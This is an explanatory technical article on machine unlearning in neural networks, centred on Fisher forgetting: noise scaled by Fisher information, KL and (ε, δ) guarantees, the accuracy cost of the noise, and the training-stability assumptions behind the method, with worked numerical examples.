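# Fisher information and noise injection for making deep networks forget training data, and what forgetting costs in accuracy

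## What it means for a network to forget training data

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it resembles one that was never trained on certain examples. One family of unlearning methods for neural networks uses Fisher information, random noise, or both. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its parameters, which helps identify the parameters to move or disturb. Noise hides the remaining traces of the deleted examples. Noise strong enough to do this can also damage everything else the network has learned, so the accuracy of the altered network matters as much as the amount of information removed.

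A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training examples. A deletion request divides these examples into the forget set, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, which contains the rest. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

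The best-known reason for deleting training data is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, but erasing a record from a database leaves its information in any model trained on it, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) points out. Model owners may also want to remove erroneous or malicious examples. Retraining without the unwanted examples removes their influence completely, but according to the same paper, it can take weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern network. It is impossible when the training data are no longer accessible, as *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes.

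One exact alternative to full retraining, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards contain deleted examples. Mercuri and colleagues report that SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchase records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task. Approximate methods instead edit the trained model's weights, and the result can differ somewhat from the retrained model.

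### Weights, outputs and chance

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) therefore describes training on a dataset D by a probability distribution over weights, P(w|D). It assesses forgetting by comparing the distribution of weights after training on all the data and then altering the network with the distribution after training without the forget set.

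An altered network may differ a good deal from a retrained one even if forgetting was perfect, since two retrained networks would also differ from each other. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any output. The plain distance between two weight vectors, which Mercuri and colleagues list among the measures in use, is therefore hard to interpret unless both runs share their random choices. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, is stricter and fixes every random choice in advance. Gunn wants to predict what a model would have answered without certain data, and fixing the randomness leaves exactly one correct prediction for each deletion.

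Closeness can apply to the weights or only to the outputs. Golatkar and colleagues use the term "readout function" for any calculation that an attacker might run on the weights, such as classifying a photograph with the network or inspecting its internal filters. They prove that the two distributions of any readout differ by no more than the two distributions of the weights, so close weight distributions guarantee close outputs. The reverse does not hold, because a network's outputs can change while most of its weights stay the same. If the owner of a digit classifier deletes the output for the digit 9, the network can no longer output "9", but the filters in its earlier layers that respond to nines remain.

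Xu and colleagues call closeness of the weight distributions strong unlearning and closeness of the final outputs weak unlearning. Weak unlearning is easier to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that the internal parameters have changed in the right way. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports models that still held recoverable information about the forget set in their internal representations, even though they had low accuracy on the forget set, had high accuracy on the retain set, and withstood an attack based on their outputs. Output tests may be enough when an attacker can only query the model (black-box access), but they are poor evidence of forgetting when the attacker has the weights (white-box access).

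Both standards allow a network to reveal some information about the forget set. If the data are photographs of faces, for example, anyone can guess that the deleted ones probably show two eyes. Residual information is only what the altered network reveals about the forget set beyond what the retain set already reveals.

### Two measures of closeness

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

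KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log P(w) − log Q(w)],

where E_P is an average over weights w drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q trade places. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a sense of scale, take two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 1.41 standard deviations apart. Their divergence is 1 nat, and a person who sees one draw, with even odds beforehand, can name the right curve 76% of the time. At 0.01 nats the figure drops to 53%.

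Golatkar and colleagues connect this divergence to residual information. If the forget set is drawn at random, the average KL divergence between the altered weights and the reference weights is an upper limit on how much any readout can reveal about any attribute of the deleted data. The limit is pessimistic because it covers an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible run, so a large value does not prove that a realistic attacker would learn much.

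The other measure is (ε, δ)-unlearning. In the form that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give it, two inequalities must hold for every set O of possible weights:

Pr[altered weights in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference weights in O] + δ

Pr[reference weights in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[altered weights in O] + δ

The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, an observer who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure which of the two procedures produced a given network. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. The (ε, δ) condition covers every event, up to the allowance δ, whereas KL divergence is an average that can hide rare but revealing cases. Mercuri and colleagues apply the same inequalities to the model's output for a given input, so a reported ε is hard to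 interpret without knowing whether it applies to weights or outputs.

The unlearning condition comes from differential privacy, which requires that the result of training depend very little on any single example. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) explains that a differentially private model already satisfies the unlearning condition for one deleted example, without any update. Unlearning is a weaker requirement because it compares the altered model only with one retrained on a particular retain set, whereas differential privacy covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

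The definition requires only that some algorithm without access to the forget set produce the reference weights. That algorithm can be ordinary retraining, or retraining followed by the same unlearning procedure, including its noise. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use the second version. Dolgova and Stich (2026) also adopt it in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, and state that the resulting guarantee concerns indistinguishability, not utility.

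A guarantee that a network is close to a reference model does not ensure that it is accurate, so accuracy has to be measured separately. A procedure that sets every weight to zero passes with ε = 0 and δ = 0, since the reference model ends up with zero weights as well. Golatkar and colleagues make the same point about KL divergence, which falls to zero as the noise added to both models grows. The simplest certified method, which Koloskova and colleagues include as a baseline, shrinks the weight vector until its length is at most C, then adds Gaussian noise of variance 8C² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² to every weight. For C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 9.7, although the entire weight vector had a length of at most 1. Noise this large makes the network useless, even though the certificate is valid. In an experiment by Dolgova and Stich, even noisy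 fine-tuning, which spreads the noise over many training steps, reduced an image classifier's test accuracy from 88% to below 20%.

### Fisher information

If changing the weights is risky, it helps to know which changes the network's outputs will barely register. For an input x, a classifier with weights w gives each possible answer y a probability p_w(y|x). The gradient of log p_w(y|x) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight moves. The Fisher information matrix is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself:

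F = E[g g'], with g = ∇ log p_w(y|x).

The prime turns a column into a row, so the entry of F in row i and column j is the average of g_i times g_j. The average runs over inputs x from the data and over answers y drawn from the network's own probabilities. (Some authors sum over the examples instead of averaging, which multiplies F by their number.)

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, explains the link with KL divergence. Let d be a small change of the weights. Then the divergence between the network's output distributions before and after the change is approximately

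½ d'Fd.

This divergence is between the outputs of two individual networks, not between distributions over weights as in the definition of forgetting. *FAdam* (2024) derives the result by expanding the divergence as a series in d. The constant term is zero because a distribution has zero divergence from itself. The linear term is minus the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one for any weights. This leaves the quadratic term, whose matrix is the average second derivative of −log p_w(y|x), which equals F.

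For example, a model of a coin flip might have a single weight p, the probability of heads. The gradient of the log-probability is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails, and averaging the squares gives F = 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, F is 4, so changing p by 0.001 gives a divergence of about ½ × 4 × 0.001², or 0.000002 nats. At p = 0.99, F is about 101, and the same change gives about 0.00005 nats, some 25 times as much, because it changes the chance of tails by a tenth. The formula holds only for small steps. It gives 0.005 nats for moving p from 0.99 to 1, but the true divergence is infinite because tails has become impossible.

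F also serves as a substitute for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Methods that jump towards the minimum of the retain-set loss need that curvature. Martens shows that when the loss is −log p_w(y|x), both matrices are averages of its second derivatives, but F uses answers drawn from the network and the Hessian uses the labels in the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the two match if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and has enough data to find it, or if it fits the training data perfectly. In least-squares regression, for example, the Hessian equals F plus a term proportional to the prediction errors, which vanishes when the errors do. In other cases F is an approximation,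 but it never contains negative curvature, which could send a step towards the minimum in the wrong direction.

Many programs compute the empirical Fisher but label it the Fisher information. The empirical Fisher takes each label y from the training data, whereas the true Fisher draws it from the network's predicted distribution. Kunstner and colleagues object that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the true one. In least squares, it weights each example by its squared prediction error, so it shrinks to zero as the fit improves, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. For the coin, if every toss in the data came up heads and the model has reached p = 0.99, the true Fisher is 101 and the empirical Fisher is 1.02.

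That is a problem for unlearning, which usually starts from a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. Rescaling the matrix would not help, because the few examples that the network still predicts badly would continue to dominate it. Saving computation is a weak reason to use this matrix, since Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one label per input from the network gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) adds that the variance of such estimates can be large enough to matter.

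### Why methods keep only the diagonal

F has one row and one column for every weight. A network with ten million weights, small by current standards, has an F with 100 trillion entries. At four bytes each they would fill 400 terabytes. The diagonal has only ten million entries and fits in 40 megabytes, which is why so many methods use it. (Kronecker-factored approximations, which keep some of the interactions within each layer, lie in between.)

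The diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F keeps one sensitivity per weight, the average squared gradient, and drops all interactions between weights. If two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The full matrix gives an estimated change of zero, but the diagonal gives a positive one. If both weights rise by the same amount, the diagonal gives half the correct value. An update based on the diagonal can therefore avoid harmless directions and rely on estimates that are too low for harmful ones. Soen and Sun cite work on networks with random weights in which most eigenvalues of F are close to zero and the rest are large, so moving the weights in most directions hardly changes the output. Fisher forgetting, the first method in this family, applies the same idea to each weight separately, adding more noise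 where the sensitivity is low.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tests how much the version of the diagonal matters in a neighbouring field, continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. The experiments used Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights with a large diagonal entry. The network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, as five successive two-class tasks, and van de Ven repeated each experiment 30 times.

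| Version of the diagonal | Labels | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All classes, weighted by the network's probabilities | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | As above, for a sample of inputs | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled | One label per input, drawn from the network | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | The label in the data | 83.3 | 817 |
| Batched empirical | Labels in the data, with gradients summed over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
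| No penalty | None | 69.5 | 627 |

Any version was far better than none. The exact diagonal did best, but it led the empirical one by 1.6 points with standard errors of about 0.7 on each figure, so the ranking is only suggestive. An easier test on handwritten digits gave a clearer result. The versions reached nearly the same best accuracy, but the best penalty strength for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Settings tuned for one version do not carry over to another, and van de Ven found that papers rarely describe which version they used. The batched version is probably the most common in that field.

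### The usual tests

Nobody can observe the full distribution over a large network's weights, so most experiments rely on indirect tests. The basic tests measure error on the forget set, the retain set and held-out test data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a properly altered model should come close to the retrained model's accuracy on all three.

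A network that has forgotten some images should misclassify them about as often as a model retrained without them. The retrained model treats those images as new, and it usually recognises new images quite well. When Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, the retrained model misclassified 19.3% of them, against 14.6% of the test set. For 100 photographs of one person in a collection of ten celebrities, the retrained model's error was 15.3%. An altered network with 100% error on those photographs would be suspicious, because an attacker could tell from its failures which photographs somebody had wanted to remove. The target error is 100% only when the request covers an entire class, because the retrained model has then never learned to predict that class. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that forget-set accuracy "should not be minimized blindly", and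 uses the absolute gap to the retrained model as its main measure.

Even a gap of zero can mislead, because two models may both get 85 of 100 deleted images right but fail on different ones. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore calls for comparing models example by example. If the retain set contains many images similar to the deleted ones, the original, retrained and altered models may all score well on the forget set, and their scores then don't show whether the altered model has forgotten anything. Mercuri and colleagues describe avoiding this problem by planting an artificial pattern with a chosen label in the forget set before training. A model is likely to give the planted label only if it trained on those examples.

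Membership inference guesses whether an example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the network is unusually confident about it. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a refined version that compares the network's probability for the correct label with the average from four models trained without the forget set. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random forget-set example looks more like training data than a random outside example does. A value of 50% means that this attack does no better than guessing, though the paper acknowledges that a stronger attack might.

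Relearn time is how much further training the altered network needs to recover its performance on the forget set. Quick recovery suggests that the information was still in the weights. Golatkar and colleagues count the passes through the data until the loss falls to a fixed threshold, and regard slow relearning as ideal. *Learning with Unlearning* trains a copy of the altered model on the forget set for five passes and compares its accuracy after each pass with that of the retrained model. Comparing against the retrained model is the sounder test, because a network damaged by heavy noise may also relearn slowly.

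## How Fisher forgetting works

Fisher forgetting adds random noise to every weight of a trained network, with the most noise on the weights that matter least for the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues derived it by solving the forgetting problem exactly for a simple kind of loss, then simplifying the solution enough to run on a deep network. The final method keeps only part of the derivation and replaces the rest with assumptions.

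### From readouts to a single objective

Let D be the full training data, D_r the retain set, and S the procedure that alters the trained weights. Golatkar and colleagues count S as successful for a readout function f if there is a second procedure S₀, with no dependence on the forget set, for which

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

The first distribution comes from training on everything and then applying S, the second from training on the retain set and then applying S₀. If the divergence is zero, someone who sees only the readout cannot tell which procedure produced it. S₀ cannot use the forget set, because otherwise it could discard its input and train a new network on all the data. The divergence could then be zero even if S left the original weights unchanged.

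The owner of a network cannot know which readout an attacker will try, so the method works with the weights themselves, whose divergence is an upper bound on that of every readout. The bound holds because a readout can give the same value for many settings of the weights, and adding their probabilities together can cancel differences but not create them. Suppose a tiny network has four possible settings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 after S and 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 for the reference. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.83 nats. A readout that cannot separate the first setting from the second, or the third from the fourth, has two possible values, each with probability 0.5 in both cases, so its divergence is zero.

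The average divergence from the retrained model is also an upper bound on residual information. The information that a readout carries about a randomly drawn forget set is the average divergence between the readout's distribution for a particular forget set and its distribution averaged over all forget sets. Replacing the averaged distribution with any other fixed distribution, such as the retrained model's, cannot reduce the average divergence.

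Forgetting alone is easy, since enough noise erases everything. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E[L_r(S(w))] + λ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

Here L_r is the loss on the retain set, and the average is over the noise in S. The weight λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each nat removed, so at λ = 0.1, removing one nat justifies up to 0.1 of extra loss.

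### Comparing runs that share a seed

The KL term is hard to compute because P(w|D) covers every network that training might produce. The local forgetting bound replaces it with something simpler. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training becomes a deterministic function of the data once the seed is known. The bound is

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) ≤ E_seed[ KL( P(S(w) | D, seed) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r, seed) ) ].

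The right-hand side describes an attacker who knows the seed as well as the weights. Ignoring the seed is a kind of readout, so the inequality follows from the previous one. But the bound can be very loose. If deleting an example swapped two hidden units in every run, the distribution over all seeds would stay the same, because each arrangement is equally likely. For every seed, though, the weights with and without the example would be quite different.

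With a fixed seed and no noise, each side of the comparison is a single point, and the divergence is infinite unless the two points coincide. Noise makes it finite. Let h(w) be a deterministic move of the original weights, and let w_r be the retrained weights from the same seed. If both procedures then add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the bound becomes

½ E[e'Σ⁻¹e], with e = h(w) − w_r.

For a single weight, this is the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance. The terms add up over the weights, which is a serious problem in a large network. A gap of 1% of the noise's standard deviation would be undetectable on one weight, but the same gap on each of ten million weights gives a bound of 500 nats.

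An owner can lower the bound by moving w closer to w_r, adding more noise in the directions where the gap is large, or both.

### Rewinding and replaying the training

The ideal move would take w exactly to w_r. Golatkar and colleagues show that this is possible if the loss is quadratic, a smooth bowl with the same curvature everywhere, and if training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let m be the minimum of the loss on all the data and A its Hessian, and let m_r and B be the same for the retain set. From starting weights w₀, training for a time t gives

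w = m + e^(−At)(w₀ − m) with the forget set, and

w_r = m_r + e^(−Bt)(w₀ − m_r) without it.

The matrix exponential e^(−At) shrinks the distance to the minimum, faster in directions of higher curvature. The owner has w and wants w_r. Solving the first equation for the starting weights gives w₀ = m + e^(At)(w − m), and substituting this into the second gives the move:

h(w) = m_r + e^(−Bt)[m + e^(At)(w − m) − m_r].

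In effect, the formula rewinds the original training to its starting point and replays it without the forget set. It is exact for every seed and every stopping time, so the gap e is zero and no noise is necessary. (The paper writes the same move in terms of gradients. Its statement of the result has the sign of one difference reversed, but the proof has it right.)

For example, a model might have one weight, w, and a loss of ½(w − x)² summed over four examples with x = 1, 2, 3 and 10. The owner wants to delete the 10. The full loss has curvature 4 and its minimum at w = 4, and the retain-set loss has curvature 3 and its minimum at w = 2. If training starts at w = 0 and stops at t = 0.25, w reaches 2.53 with the 10 and 1.06 without it. Rewinding training on the full loss moves w from 2.53 back to 0, and replaying it on the retain-set loss moves w from 0 to 1.06.

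If training runs until it converges, the starting point no longer matters and the move simplifies to a Newton step:

h(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w).

In the example, this step goes from 4 to 2, the correct answer for a converged model. A Newton step approximates the result of finished training, so it would also take the half-trained model from 2.53 to 2, although the matching retrained model is at 1.06. In a small logistic-regression test where training stopped early, Golatkar and colleagues found it critical to use the full formula.

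The full formula can greatly magnify errors, though. Rewinding multiplies distances by e^(At), a factor of about 10⁴³ in a direction of curvature 100 at t = 1. Real training takes discrete, noisy steps, and rewinding would magnify any departure from gradient flow by that factor. The paper's implementation merges the two exponentials into e^((A−B)t), which is only an approximation for most matrices, and caps the eigenvalues of A − B at 1/t, so that distances grow by at most a factor of e in any direction.

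The owner can compute the Newton step even when the retain set is no longer available. At the minimum of the full loss, the gradients from the forget set and the retain set cancel, so the retain gradient is the negative of the forget gradient. The Hessian B is A minus the Hessian of the forget set. An owner who stored A at the end of training therefore needs only the examples to be deleted. In the example, the gradient of the deleted term at w = 4 is −6 and the remaining curvature is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives the same step of −2.

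### How much noise to add in each direction

A real loss is not quadratic, so h(w) differs from w_r by some error. Golatkar and colleagues model this error as Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_h. They then replace the KL term in the Forgetting Lagrangian with its same-seed bound and look for the noise covariance Σ that minimises the result.

Noise with mean zero changes the loss only through the curvature. The linear term of the expansion averages out, and the quadratic term adds ½ tr(BΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The KL bound becomes ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h). The quantity to minimise is

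L_r(h(w)) + ½ tr(BΣ) + ½λ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h).

Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives B = λΣ⁻¹Σ_hΣ⁻¹, or equivalently

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h.

If the error is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction, then Σ_h = σ_h²I and the solution is

Σ = √(λσ_h²) B^(−1/2).

In a single direction with curvature b and noise variance s, the noise adds ½bs to the loss, and the weighted KL bound is ½λσ_h²/s. The square root comes from minimizing their sum, which is smallest at s = √(λσ_h²/b), so a direction with 100 times the curvature gets one tenth of the noise variance. To generate this noise, a program multiplies standard normal numbers by the square root of Σ, which is (λσ_h²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4). The exponent −1/2 therefore applies to the covariance of the noise and −1/4 to its size.

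Suppose B = diag(100, 1), so the loss is steep in one direction and fairly flat in the other, and λσ_h² = 0.0001. The best noise variances are 0.01/√100 = 0.001 in the steep direction and 0.01/√1 = 0.01 in the flat one. The added loss is ½(100 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.055. The KL bound is ½σ_h²(1/0.001 + 1/0.01) = 550σ_h², which is 0.55 nats if σ_h² = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Isotropic noise with the same bound needs a variance of 1/550, or about 0.0018, in both directions and adds about 0.092 to the loss.

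| Noise (with σ_h² = 0.001) | Steep variance | Flat variance | Added loss | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, λ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Isotropic, same KL bound | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.092 | 0.55 |
| Optimal, λ = 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.275 |

Shaping the noise saves 40% of the damage here, and it would save more if the curvatures differed more. But it doesn't remove the trade-off. Doubling every noise variance doubles the added loss and halves the KL bound, so their product stays constant. For the optimal shape the product is

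(added loss) × (KL bound) = ¼σ_h² (tr B^(1/2))².

In this quadratic model, halving the limit on residual information therefore always doubles the added loss. The last row of the table shows this. Its λ is four times as large because the noise variance grows only with the square root of λ.

Changing λ moves the model along this curve but doesn't lower the curve. To reduce both the KL bound and the added loss, the weights must be closer to those of the retrained model before noise is added. If a better move halved the typical error σ_h, the KL bound would fall to a quarter at the same added loss.

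The result concerns loss rather than accuracy. A classifier's loss can rise somewhat without changing any of its predictions, and strong noise can move the weights far outside the region where a quadratic approximation of the loss holds.

### What is left in a deep network

The Hessian of a deep network is too large to compute and may contain negative curvature, for which B^(−1/2) makes no sense. Golatkar and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix F instead, evaluated at the trained weights on the retain set, and keep only its diagonal. They report that the diagonal was not good enough for a full Newton step but was still good enough for adding noise. So they dropped the step and set h(w) = w. Fisher forgetting is what remains:

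S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n,

where n is a list of independent standard normal numbers.

The paper gives no theoretical reason why the same matrix works for one purpose but not the other, but a small example provides one. Suppose ten weights affect the output only through their sum, the loss is ½b times the squared error of the sum, and the sum is too large by r. Each diagonal entry of the curvature matrix is b, and each entry of the gradient is br. A Newton step based on the diagonal lowers every weight by r, so the sum falls by 10r instead of r. The sum is now too small by 9r, and the loss is 81 times as high as before.

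Noise does not have this problem if it is independent for each weight. The noise adds ½ tr(BΣ) to the loss, and independence makes Σ diagonal, so the off-diagonal entries of B drop out of the trace. The diagonal of B therefore gives the exact increase in loss within the quadratic model. However, it does not reveal combinations of weight changes that leave the loss unchanged, along which correlated noise could be very large.

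The whole procedure can be used on linear models. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) uses both the Newton step and the F^(−1/4) noise, and can split a deletion into batches, taking several smaller Newton steps instead of one large one. This gives a more accurate model but takes longer. For linear logistic regression F equals the Hessian, so substituting one for the other introduces no error. The matrix is still slow to work with when there are many weights. Mercuri and colleagues cite tests on linear classifiers in which the method was up to 50 times as fast as retraining on data with few features, but only about 1.8 times as fast on data with many.

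Without the Newton step, the forget set affects the procedure only through its exclusion from F, which determines the noise. This exclusion can matter a great deal when the request covers a whole class. Golatkar and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits from the same seed, one with the fives and one without. Some filters had specialised in fives and differed between the networks, while others were identical. A filter that responds only to fives has low sensitivity on the other digits, so it receives strong noise. A filter whose sensitivity on the retain set is 1% of another's receives noise with ten times the variance.

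Deleting 100 images from a training set of 50,000 hardly changes the Fisher information, which is averaged over the remaining images, unless the deleted images have unusually large gradients. The noise is therefore nearly the same whichever 100 images the owner wants to delete, and the method's success depends on the original weights already being close to those of a network retrained without the images.

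The formula also depends on σ_h², which is unknown because measuring it would require the retrained weights, and an owner who had those would not need to unlearn anything. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore merge λσ_h² into a single setting, α, chosen by experiment. With α chosen this way, λ no longer specifies how much loss to trade for each nat.

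The approximation of F that Becker and Liebig write down also takes its labels from the data, so it is the empirical Fisher. In the earlier example of a coin that always came up heads, the true Fisher was about 100 times the empirical one, so using the empirical Fisher with the same α would give about ten times the noise variance.

### What the method assumes about training

With h(w) = w, the noise must cover the entire difference between the original and the retrained weights. Golatkar and colleagues assume that this difference is small because the forget set is a small part of the data and because training is stable, meaning that two runs with the same seed end with similar weights if their datasets differ in only a few examples.

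The idea comes from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets that differ in one of n examples. Each step updates the weights using one randomly chosen example. Let α now be the step size and G the maximum gradient length. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on an example that both datasets share cannot widen the gap between the two runs' weights. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs, which widens the gap by at most 2αG. After T steps, the expected gap is therefore at most 2αGT/n, a bound that shrinks as the dataset grows.

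Because a deep network's loss is not convex, even a shared step can widen the gap, by a factor of at most 1 + αβ, where β limits the curvature. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the bound allows 1% growth per step, which compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a useful result for such losses if the step size shrinks during training and the number of steps is limited. They use the fact that the two runs are identical until the differing example appears, and the chance that it appears within the first m steps is at most m/n. This helps less when there are many examples to delete, since one of them will probably appear early.

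Some experiments support the assumption. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, trained a convolutional network twice from the same seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the final weights was small relative to the curvature of the loss. Golatkar and colleagues plotted the retain-set loss along the straight line from an original network to its retrained counterpart and found it convex and almost flat. A lot of noise can therefore be added along this line with little increase in retain-set loss, and noise in this direction best hides the difference between the two networks.

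However, their networks had been pre-trained on other data, and later work suggests that this was essential. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks with all randomness fixed, including the data order, and slightly changed one copy during training. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably made the two copies diverge and end in separate regions of low loss, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change later in training did not have this effect. Wider or shallower networks and a slower build-up of the learning rate made training more stable, but did not eliminate the early instability.

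Deleting an example slightly changes the weights at the first update that would have used it. In a network that starts from random weights, that update can easily fall in the unstable early phase of training. The original and retrained networks may then end far apart, which makes the same-seed bound very large. A large bound wouldn't prove that much information remains, because the distributions over all seeds could still be close, but the bound couldn't show that they are.

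Pre-training gives both runs the same starting weights and leaves them less time to diverge. Golatkar and colleagues report that it greatly improves the bound. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied widely between tasks and more pre-training made some language models less stable. However, the guarantee covers only the data used after pre-training. It does not apply to a request to delete an image from the pre-training set, because both networks started from weights already trained on that image. Golatkar and colleagues left forgetting without pre-training as an open problem.

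Checking the bound requires a retrained network from the same seed, so it is a tool for experiments and not something an owner could use to avoid retraining. The calculation is also less forgiving than the formula with a shared Σ suggests. Each network has its own Fisher matrix and so its own noise covariance, Σ_o for the original and Σ_r for the retrained one. For k weights the divergence is

½[ tr(Σ_r⁻¹Σ_o) + (w_r − w)'Σ_r⁻¹(w_r − w) − k + log(|Σ_r|/|Σ_o|) ],

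where the vertical bars denote determinants. Even if the two networks had identical weights, a mismatch of 1% in every noise variance would contribute about 250 nats in a network with ten million weights. Golatkar and colleagues computed the bound from a single seed, although the theory calls for an average over many.

### A different exponent, and noise found by optimisation

The experiments scale the noise differently from the derivation. In their appendix, Golatkar and colleagues remark that scaling the noise by F^(−1/2) worked better than the derived F^(−1/4). The covariance is then proportional to F⁻¹ instead of F^(−1/2), so a weight with 100 times the sensitivity gets one hundredth of the noise variance instead of one tenth. Later users adopted this version. Becker and Liebig followed the published implementation and describe its departures from the formula as purely empirical. *The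 Unseen Threat* (2026), which compares Fisher forgetting with 10 other methods, describes it as Gaussian noise with a variance scaled by the inverse of F, which also fits the appendix better than the derivation.

The change would be a mistake if the error were isotropic. In the example with B = diag(100, 1), noise with covariance proportional to B⁻¹ adds 0.092 to the loss for a KL bound of 0.55 nats, the same as isotropic noise. But the condition ΣBΣ = λΣ_h also holds for other kinds of error. If Σ_h is proportional to B⁻¹, meaning that the original and retrained weights differ most in the flat directions, the best Σ is also proportional to B⁻¹.

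There is good reason to expect that kind of error without the Newton step. In the quadratic model with converged training, the gap between the two networks' weights is the Newton step, B⁻¹ times the gradient of the forget set. If the deleted examples are a random sample and the network's probabilities match the true ones, the covariance of their gradients is proportional to F, and therefore to B. The covariance of the gap is then proportional to B⁻¹BB⁻¹ = B⁻¹. So the derivation's condition favours F^(−1/2) when the method adds noise without moving the weights first. The paper doesn't give this explanation, and it would not cover a forget set consisting of a single class.

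The effect can be large. If the error variances are 0.00002 in the steep direction and 0.002 in the flat one, the derived noise, with variances of 0.001 and 0.01, has a KL bound of 0.11 nats. Noise with variances of 0.00055 and 0.055 adds the same 0.055 to the loss but has a bound of only 0.036 nats.

Golatkar and colleagues also propose a variational version, which finds the noise by optimisation. They argue that, since the owner does not know the direction from w to w_r, it makes sense to add as much noise as possible in every direction while keeping the loss low. The method keeps the weights fixed and chooses Σ to minimise

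E[L_r(w + n)] − λ log|Σ|,

where n is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The second term rewards larger noise. If there is one variance per weight, log|Σ| is the sum of their logarithms. For a quadratic loss the solution is Σ = 2λB⁻¹, which again corresponds to F^(−1/2) noise, and each direction then adds the same amount, λ, to the loss.

Achille and colleagues reached almost the same formula by asking how precisely a network's weights need to be stored. They minimise the loss plus a penalty for departing from a broad Gaussian distribution around zero, and find a covariance proportional to the inverse of the sum of the Hessian and a constant. The constant keeps the noise finite in completely flat directions, where the formulas of Fisher forgetting would give infinite noise.

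The variational version should be more robust because it measures the loss over the whole area that the noise covers, while the Fisher matrix uses gradients at a single point. A weight might sit on a small flat spot with the loss rising steeply on both sides. Its measured sensitivity would be close to zero, so Fisher forgetting would add enormous noise and move the weight to where the loss is high. The variational optimisation would settle on less noise because noise of that size raises the loss. However, it needs its own training run, whereas Fisher forgetting needs only one set of gradients.

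However, the two versions use λ differently. In the Forgetting Lagrangian, λ multiplies a divergence from the retrained model. The variational objective instead applies λ to the log-determinant of the noise and doesn't include w_r or σ_h, so two deletion requests with nearly the same retain-set loss would get nearly the same noise, even if one of them would have moved the retrained weights ten times as far. The gap's contribution to the KL bound would then be 100 times as large for that request.

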